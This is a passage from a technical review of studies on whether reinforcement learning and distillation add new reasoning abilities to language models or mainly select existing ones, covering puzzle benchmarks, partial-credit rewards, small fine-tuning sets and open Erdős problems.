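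*Select and Improve* (2026) reached a different conclusion about what a model needs beforehand. The researchers ran reinforcement learning on chains of three to five algebra problems, in which each problem uses the previous one's result. Scores rose substantially if the earlier fine-tuning had included some two-problem chains, but not at all if it had included only separate problems, although the model could solve each kind of problem.

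The two findings may be compatible, because Yuan and colleagues trained on simple combinations and the other study started with longer chains. Suppose a model passes a result correctly from one part to the next 1% of the time and makes no other mistakes. With 16 sampled answers per problem, it would solve about 15% of two-part chains at least once, but only 0.16% of three-part chains. The model could then learn from the two-part chains but would get almost no signal from the longer ones. The studies also used different tasks and models, so this is only one possible explanation.

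Most other evidence also indicates that practising skills separately is not enough for models to learn to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on pairs of mathematical skills, but included no problems that needed both. Accuracy on the separate skills often exceeded 69%, but in almost all cases the models failed to combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, while training on individual skills helped less with combined tasks.

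### A puzzle language that no model had seen

Sun and colleagues built a set of programming tasks called DELTA to look for skills that a model clearly lacked. One group of tasks comes from *Manufactoria*, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a text-based programming language for it and wrote new puzzles, so no pre-training data could contain the solutions. In the HAS family of puzzles, the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence of colours.

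Sun and colleagues used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained. It solved none of the HAS puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. If this result includes all 100 test puzzles, the model failed 12,800 times. A model with a success rate of about 2% could still fail all 128 attempts at one puzzle, but 12,800 failures on similar puzzles suggest that the average rate was below 0.03%.

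Reinforcement learning with an all-or-nothing reward didn't help, because the model never wrote a program that earned the reward. The researchers therefore began with partial credit, rewarding each program for the share of test cases it passed. The model's progress levelled off after about 100 steps, when it still wrote almost no fully correct programs. The researchers then switched to rewarding only fully correct programs. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of the programs worked. Then the success rate suddenly rose, and the model eventually solved all the test puzzles.

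Sun and colleagues call this grokking, a term for networks that memorise their training examples and only much later learn the general rule. But a sudden rise doesn't show that the model discovered anything at that moment, because selecting a rare mode can also produce a long plateau followed by a jump. If ordinary gradient ascent adjusts the weights of two fixed modes, one always right and the other always wrong, raising the right mode's weight from 0.01% to 1% takes about 80 times as long as raising it from 1% to 90%. Each step in the experiment used 768 answers, so even a success rate of 0.01% would have given the model about 35 successes to learn from over 450 steps.

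The better evidence for a new skill is that the model failed thousands of times before training and succeeded completely afterward. The need for partial credit also matters. Apparently the model first had to learn to write programs that were close enough to correct for a complete solution to turn up.

Practice on some related puzzles could replace partial credit. Training on puzzles about matching colour patterns led to near-complete success on HAS, but training on puzzles of similar difficulty that treated the colours as digits of a number didn't. If practice had helped by making the model more careful or persistent in general, both kinds would probably have worked, so the benefit seems to have come from practising a specific method. On a harder family of puzzles called PREPEND, partial credit didn't produce any complete solutions.

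In another part of DELTA, the model wrote programs to simulate balls bouncing inside polygons. The researchers trained it on six kinds of basic problem, with 1,000 examples of each. Its success rate on these rose suddenly to about 70%. The trained model solved 50% to 75% of slightly harder problems, 15% to 50% of medium ones, and fewer than 10% of hard ones.

The model also solved 60% to 70% of some combinations it hadn't practised, such as a moving box with gravity, where it had scored close to zero before. This is much better than OMEGA's results on combined skills. Sun and colleagues suggest that combining skills is easier in code, because a program can often join two pieces unchanged, while a mathematical problem may need a new idea to connect the skills. The model still scored close to zero on problems with qualitatively different motion, such as a ball that bounces in a perfectly repeating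 path.

### Partial credit and rare answers

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) used two tasks, producing a particular line from a film and solving one problem from the 2025 AIME. They fine-tuned some copies of a model to make the right answer more likely and others to make it less likely, then ran reinforcement learning on all of them.

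They compared an all-or-nothing reward with partial credit. For the film line, the partial-credit reward was 1 − D/n, where D is the number of single-character changes needed to turn the output into the target and n is the number of characters in the longer of the two texts. For example, "cat" would earn 0.75 if the target were "cart".

The AIME problem asks how many pairs of whole numbers from −100 to 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), so the solutions lie on two lines, with 67 and 51 valid points. The lines share the point (0, 0), so the answer is 117. Another language model checked each solution for five such steps and gave more credit for the later ones. An answer of 118, which counts the shared point twice, received a score of 0.6.

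The table gives the percentage of correct outputs:

| Task and model | Before | All-or-nothing reward | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film line, Qwen2-7B | 3.52 | 99.9 | Over 98 |
| Film line, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48 | 10.0 | 48.8 |
| Film line, Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31 | 0.71 | 7.0 |
| Film line, Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AIME problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.92 | 10.2 | 92.2 |
| AIME problem, same model after suppression | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

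Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently detailed and accurate reward can teach behaviour that the base model almost never produces. Their results support the narrower claim that partial credit can make rare answers much more common. It failed wherever the researchers had measured a starting rate of zero, and the two answers it made more common were already likely to appear within the usual sampling budgets. A model that solves the AIME problem in 3.9% of attempts would almost certainly solve it at least once in 128 attempts, and one that produces the film line 0.48% of the time has a 71% chance of producing it at least once in 256.

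The partial credit also helped the model a good deal. It marked out the main steps of one problem, and the researchers tested the model on that same problem. The model may have learned a method that works on similar equations, but the experiment doesn't show this. Clay and colleagues do report that the model combined partial steps into valid solutions that differed from the one they had used for fine-tuning.

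The suppressed model also improved, even though it never gave the right answer. Its average reward rose to about 0.6, the reward for completing all five steps without the right final answer, or for answering 118. It may have learned most of the method while the earlier training still kept it from writing 117, so scoring only the final answer could miss much of what it learned.

Clay and colleagues also suggest that random rewards reinforce a model's likely answers most, because the model samples those answers most often. Accuracy can rise if the training problems cover a narrow subject in which the model already does well. If they cover many subjects, random rewards reinforce all sorts of behaviour and the model gets worse.

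Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved after training with random rewards on 100 mathematics problems. When the training used 10,000 prompts from ordinary chats instead, the model hardly improved on one mathematics test and got worse on another. Random rewards on 100 mathematics problems lowered a fine-tuned OLMo 3 model's GSM8K score from 86% to about 32%, while its general knowledge and instruction following barely changed. Training on 10,000 mixed prompts eventually damaged all three.

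The OLMo result shows that making a model more certain can badly hurt its performance, even in a subject where it started out well. That doesn't fit the simplest form of the account, in which a high starting score should lead to improvement. Frequent sampling also can't explain the effect without something like the clipping that Shao and colleagues describe. The two sets of prompts for Qwen differed in subject, number and breadth, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

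### Problems with no initial success

A problem gives GRPO no signal if every sampled answer is wrong. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, express the chance of a useful group of G answers as

q = 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

where p is the model's success rate. The two subtracted terms are the chances that all the answers are wrong and that all are right. With 16 answers, raising the success rate from zero to 1% gives the problem a 15% chance of providing a signal each time it comes up.

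Cai and colleagues tried to create these first successes. They sampled 256 answers to each training problem and picked 20 to 43 problems that the model rarely or never solved. They fine-tuned the model on detailed solutions to these problems written by a stronger model, then ran GRPO on a larger set of problems. They did this three times, moving to harder problems when the model was ready for them.

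The curriculum raised the average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points across five models and three mathematics tests, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each model's failures separately, the starting models had failed to solve 538 test problems. After the curriculum, they could solve 226 of these. The number of unsolved problems fell only to 350, so the models must have lost the ability to solve 38 problems that they could solve before.

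Chance alone should produce about as many losses as gains, so 226 gains against 38 losses is good evidence that coverage really improved.

It is less clear that reinforcement learning was responsible. The comparison didn't include a model that was only fine-tuned on the teacher's solutions, or one that followed the curriculum without them. The teacher provided fewer than 50 solutions per round, which couldn't have taught the model the answers to hundreds of test problems but could have introduced a useful way of working that reinforcement learning then made more common.

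Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 15.2% on MATH-500, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 49.8%. The reasoning model may often have failed to finish its answers properly, in which case part of its improvement was only in format. And the curriculum wasn't always better than ordinary RLVR, which achieved a higher pass@256 for Qwen3-8B on two of the three tests.

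### Were the parts already there?

People who think that post-training mainly selects existing abilities can reply that the models in every successful experiment started with the necessary skills and only learned to combine them in new ways. Yuan and colleagues' model knew the functions, Zhang and colleagues' models knew the operations, and the DELTA model could read instructions and write programs. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* formalizes a similar idea with a model in which a problem's description determines which reusable modules a solution uses.

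The failures support this reply. Reinforcement learning didn't help when the new setting was almost absent from pre-training, when the model had no measurable probability of producing the film line at the start, or when a bouncing-ball problem needed a different kind of solution. Reinforcement learning seems to need something to build on, and often a reward for partial progress.

But if knowing the parts counts as having the skill, the reply also implies that anyone who knows the rules of chess has a grandmaster's skill, because they know all the moves in a grandmaster's game. With ten known operations, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of 20, and choosing one of them takes about 66 bits of information. A large part of being good at mathematics or programming is knowing which steps to combine. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) draws a similar distinction and argues that a task can be learnable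 even if the base model never produces a complete solution, as long as the model has the right ingredients.

The reply also changes the original claim. If every mode fails on a HAS puzzle, no weighting of the modes can solve it. Treating each operation as a mode would avoid this problem, but then any correct solution would count as selection. The weak version of the argument is easier to test. The HAS experiment contradicts it at 128 attempts per problem, though the experiment started from a post-trained model and used puzzles designed to be unfamiliar.

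Most reinforcement learning on mathematics may still be closer to selecting skills the base model already has than to adding new ones. The training problems resemble those in pre-training, and base models can often solve them with enough attempts. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the same algorithm can make one skill more reliable and extend another, depending on what the model can already do and how hard the training problems are. A gain on a familiar test is therefore weak evidence of what training could do on an unfamiliar one.

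These results can all be explained without a more competent persona. The preparation that worked was practice with similar patterns in HAS and practice at combining functions in Yuan and colleagues' study. Both look more like learning a procedure than adopting a better author's manner. When a model can't make even partial progress, reinforcement learning has nothing to reward, and the missing procedure has to come from another source, such as a stronger model's solutions.

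## Gains from stronger teachers and results beyond human authors

When a model can't find solutions by itself, developers can fine-tune it on solutions written by a stronger model. In this process, called distillation, the stronger model is the teacher and the other is the student. Distillation may bring out a way of reasoning that the student already had, or it may supply something that the student couldn't have found. Solutions to problems that no human had solved also seem to come from outside the corpus, and they raise a similar question.

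### Why a teacher can reach further than a reward

Yue and colleagues examined a model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on R1's written reasoning. It solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts per problem they tested, whereas models trained by reinforcement learning fell behind their base models when allowed many attempts. The researchers conclude that distillation gives a student model new reasoning patterns.

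Reinforcement learning can only reward steps that the model itself writes, so a step that the model almost never takes seldom earns a reward. Fine-tuning on a teacher's solution that contains the step raises the step's probability directly, however unlikely it was before.

The higher curve therefore shows that the student can reach more solutions, but not what it learned from the teacher. This could be a method, such as checking each result, or knowledge, such as a theorem it had never encountered.

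### What a thousand examples can do

If distillation mainly brings out existing ability, a few good examples should be enough. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collected 59,029 questions, had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model write its reasoning for each, and kept 1,000 questions that were difficult, varied and well formatted. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on them took 26 minutes on 16 processors. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) narrowed tens of millions of problems to 817 and chose detailed solutions written by people and several models, including R1.

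The table gives percent accuracy on AIME 2024 for 32-billion-parameter models:

| Training set | Examples | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct) | 0 | 26.7 | Muennighoff and colleagues |
| s1's selection | 1,000 | 50.0 | Muennighoff and colleagues |
| s1's full collection | 59,000 | 53.3 | Muennighoff and colleagues |
| DeepSeek's distillation of R1 | 800,000 | 72.6 | Muennighoff and colleagues |
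| None (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct) | 0 | 16.5 | Ye and colleagues |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1 | Ye and colleagues |
| OpenThoughts, written by R1 | 114,000 | 50.2 | Ye and colleagues |
| NuminaMath | 100,000 | 6.5 | Ye and colleagues |

(The two groups sampled answers differently, which may explain the different starting scores. The gap amounts to about three of the 30 problems.)

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model already had the ability to reason and that their fine-tuning "just activates it". Their automatic grader marked only 53.6% of the 1,000 training solutions as correct, so the examples can't have worked mainly by supplying right answers. Voting over 64 answers from the original model still scored lower than the fine-tuned model, so averaging out errors doesn't fully explain the gain.

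Training on 100,000 NuminaMath solutions made the model worse at mathematics than it had been before. It probably picked up a poorer way of working from the solutions, which Ye and colleagues criticise as uncurated, rather than forgetting that much mathematics. In another experiment, they kept the same 500 problems and varied only the quality of the solutions. Training on the clearest and most thoroughly checked solutions produced an AIME score about 15 points higher than training on the worst ones. Both results fit the middle version of the argument from mixed authors, in which training selects a strategy.

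Ye and colleagues also fine-tuned an older Qwen model of the same size and architecture on the 817 examples. It scored 10.0% on the AIME, against 57.1% for the newer model. They attribute the difference to the newer model's pre-training, which included better mathematics and code. This supports the view that fine-tuning elicits abilities a model already has, although the final scores don't show how much each model gained. The newer model may also have seen some of the test questions, a problem that came up earlier with random rewards.

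A thousand examples may also contain a lot of information. If each solution has 5,000 tokens and the student needs half a bit per token to predict it, the set contains 2.5 million bits. The program that brought Olmo 3 to 72.2% on GSM8K needed only 4,358 bits. Both groups also started from a model that had already been post-trained, so neither result shows what 1,000 examples would do for a base model.

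It is unclear from these scores whether training on more examples helps more. The model trained on the full s1 collection scored 3.3 points higher than the one trained on the 1,000 selected examples, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 13 points lower to 20 points higher. Models trained on DeepSeek's 800,000 examples scored much higher, but those examples came from a different teacher. The scores also come from single attempts, so they don't show whether the small sets increased coverage, where Yue and colleagues saw the effect of distillation most clearly.

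### Separating method from knowledge

In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) tried to teach Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to reason like a stronger model, QwQ-32B, without teaching it new mathematics. They sampled 256 answers from the smaller model to each of 7,500 training questions and dropped the questions it never solved. They then fine-tuned it on QwQ-32B's correct solutions to the remaining questions. They reasoned that these solutions would teach it no new mathematics because it could already solve the questions. They compared the fine-tuned model with DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size, which had learned from 800,000 responses by R1.

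With one attempt per problem, the student that learned only the method improved from 60% to 68% on MATH-500, but its base model caught up as the number of attempts grew. DeepSeek's model stayed ahead of the base model. On AIME 2025, it solved 21 of the 30 problems within 256 attempts, while the base model solved 17 and was still at 17 after 512 attempts.

Kim and colleagues also looked at 18 MATH-500 problems that the base model had solved one to four times in 256 attempts. DeepSeek's model failed to solve two of them, and the method-only student seven. Chance alone would cause two or three failures if the 18 problems were spread evenly over that range, so only the student's result suggests a real loss.

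They conclude that distillation extends what a model can solve only when it adds new knowledge. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the two students differed in more than knowledge. One was trained on at most 30,000 examples, and the other on up to 800,000 from a different teacher, probably covering more varied problems. Leaving out every question the base model failed also removed the hardest questions, which may require methods that easier ones don't. A fairer test would use one teacher and equally large training sets, and vary only whether the base model could already solve the questions.

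In another experiment, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on correct answers from two sources. Training on the base model's own answers raised its test score from 62.6% to 63.4%. Training on answers from a version trained by reinforcement learning raised it to 74.2%, close to that version's 74.8%. The researchers infer that reinforcement learning had produced better answers than any the base model could give.

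Mode selection can explain part of this result. In the running example, the competent mode produces 63% of the base model's correct answers, and 99% after post-training has raised that mode's weight to 0.95. Fine-tuning the base model until the mode's weight matches its share of the answers would give an accuracy of 0.58 with the first set of answers and 0.79 with the second. But the same calculation predicts a large gain from training on the model's own answers, and the actual gain was under one point. Accuracy on the training questions rose by 10.7 points, so the model may have memorised its answers instead of learning which mode had produced them.

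*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) found that the strongest teacher isn't always the best one, as it would be if students learned by imitating the most competent author available. R1's reasoning often failed to produce a strong 3-billion-parameter student, and models with 235 and 671 billion parameters were often worse teachers than QwQ-32B. Teachers from a distant model family also tended to give poorer results. A student apparently benefits most from reasoning that isn't too far from what it would write itself, which makes sense if distillation has to build on existing habits.

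The teacher doesn't need to be a larger model, though, because expert solutions can evidently supply much of what one would. *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a way to learn from expert solutions without a larger model. Models trained this way reached about the same pass@128 as models distilled from a much larger one. The method helped less with Llama 3.1 8B, which was weaker at mathematics to begin with.

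A teacher can help a student model without training it. In *TeachBench* (2026), models tutored a student model in conversation, and the best tutor raised the student's pass@1 by 7.63 points but hardly changed its pass@64. Because pass@64 was already close to the maximum, this is only weak evidence that tutoring elicited abilities the student already had.

### Measuring what training adds

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that the name of a training method doesn't determine whether it elicits capabilities or creates them. Fine-tuning can give a model abilities it lacked if a stronger model wrote the demonstrations, and reinforcement learning can merely reinforce what the model already does. They define a model's "accessible support" as the set of behaviours it can produce within a practical budget. In their terms,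 training elicits capabilities when it makes behaviours in this set more frequent, and creates them when it enlarges the set.

Their theory also shows how eliciting an ability can look like creating one, since a small change in the KL penalty β can make the ability seem to appear suddenly. A rare answer becomes more common than its rival only if its reward advantage divided by β exceeds the natural logarithm of how many times rarer it was. For an answer that was a million times rarer, that logarithm is 13.8, so if the rare answer earns a reward of 1 and its rival earns 0, the two are equally likely at β = 0.072. At β = 0.1 the rare answer is still about 45 times rarer, while at β = 0.05 it is almost 500 times more common.

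Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much information fine-tuning puts into a model. Their measure is

EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − L)

where ℓᵢ is the number of bits the model needs to predict example i just before training on it, and L is the average number the finished model needs for a new example. If four examples cost 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits and the finished model needs 0.5, the model has absorbed 3 bits. A large gain in accuracy from few bits suggests that the ability was already there, while an ability that needs many bits was probably new. Two models can start with the same score and differ greatly in this respect. The paper supports the measure with proofs and toy models and leaves experiments to a companion paper. Applying the measure to s1 or to DeepSeek's distilled models could help to show which kind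 of gain they made.

### Whether fine-tuning adds facts

Facts are the clearest example of what mode selection can't supply. If no author in the corpus mentioned a person's year of birth, a model can't find it by imitating a different author. Kim and colleagues' explanation depends on the student having gained knowledge, but they infer this from the problems it solved and don't identify which theorems or facts it learned.

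Neither of the usual measures works well for isolated facts. A model that guesses among 100 plausible birth years has a 92% chance of including the right one in 256 attempts, so pass@256 would count a fact the model never learned as known. Donoway and colleagues' measure would instead understate how much a model has learned. They show that it is close to zero for random labels, because learning one label doesn't help to predict another. Unrelated facts don't help to predict each other either, so the measure would stay close to zero even if a model memorised a thousand birth years.

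It is still unclear whether fine-tuning reliably adds facts. Olmo 3's recall of facts fell slightly during reinforcement learning while its mathematics improved, but that training wasn't meant to teach facts. A direct test would be to train a model on invented facts, then ask about them in new words and in questions that combine two of them, so that the model couldn't pass by repeating a sentence from the training data. The test should also check whether the model can still recall facts it learned earlier.

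### Problems that nobody had solved

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, many of them still open. For a test described in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the mathematician Thomas Bloom picked 68 that he considered significant and difficult. None had a known solution in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. It gets one attempt per problem, with up to $300 of computation and 72 hours of working time.

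A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with larger budgets, which brought Astra's total to five. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, so luck is unlikely to explain those two. The test may understate the models' ability because it required solutions in Lean. An OpenAI model's earlier solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

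The number of solutions has grown since. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 had solutions by October 29, 2026, many of them from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. That count includes solutions by anyone, using any method, so it isn't comparable with Astra's two.

Astra can't have copied a proof that nobody had written, but a new proof doesn't rule out selection among existing ways of working, since these can produce text that no author ever wrote. For example, a model that imitates careful arithmetic can add two 30-digit numbers that probably nobody has added before. Similarly, a model that imitates a competent mathematician may reach a new theorem by combining known steps in a new order.

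Search makes this more plausible. Astra worked for hours with a proof checker, algebra software and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, and it could delegate work to copies of itself. One "attempt" can therefore include many tries. If each idea has a 0.1% chance of working and the checker can detect success, 3,000 independent ideas give a 95% chance of at least one success. Post-training might have improved the ideas, or it might only have made the model keep trying for longer.

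Sometimes a model hasn't solved a problem mainly because nobody has asked it to. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in August that Astra had produced ten results on open problems, with Lean proofs but no peer review yet. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes an observer who says that two other models, Sol and Fable, have since proved one of them in ordinary chats. If so, Astra's training wasn't necessary for that result, although knowing that a problem is solvable helps considerably. OpenAI also admitted to failures on other problems but didn't say how many, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* points out, so the success rate is unknown.

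To find out what post-training contributed, researchers would need Astra's base model, which OpenAI hasn't made public. They would give the base and post-trained models the same tools, papers and computation, and compare how often each solves the same new problems. The base model would also need examples of how to use the tools, since it might otherwise fail only because it didn't use a suitable format. Checkpoints from late pre-training would help too, because developers may already have added worked reasoning to the training data by then.

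Such a comparison would cost about $51,000 per problem, assuming 256 attempts at $200 each. A base model could also fail every attempt despite having most of the necessary skill, because small errors compound over a long proof. So researchers could also start the base model partway through Astra's successful proofs and see how often it finds the next step. If it usually did, post-training would mainly have made the model more reliable or better at searching. If it almost never found certain crucial steps, even with different prompts and many samples, that would be much stronger evidence that post-training had added something new. Olmo 3's published checkpoints already allow the same comparison on easier problems, as long as the problems are newer than its training data.
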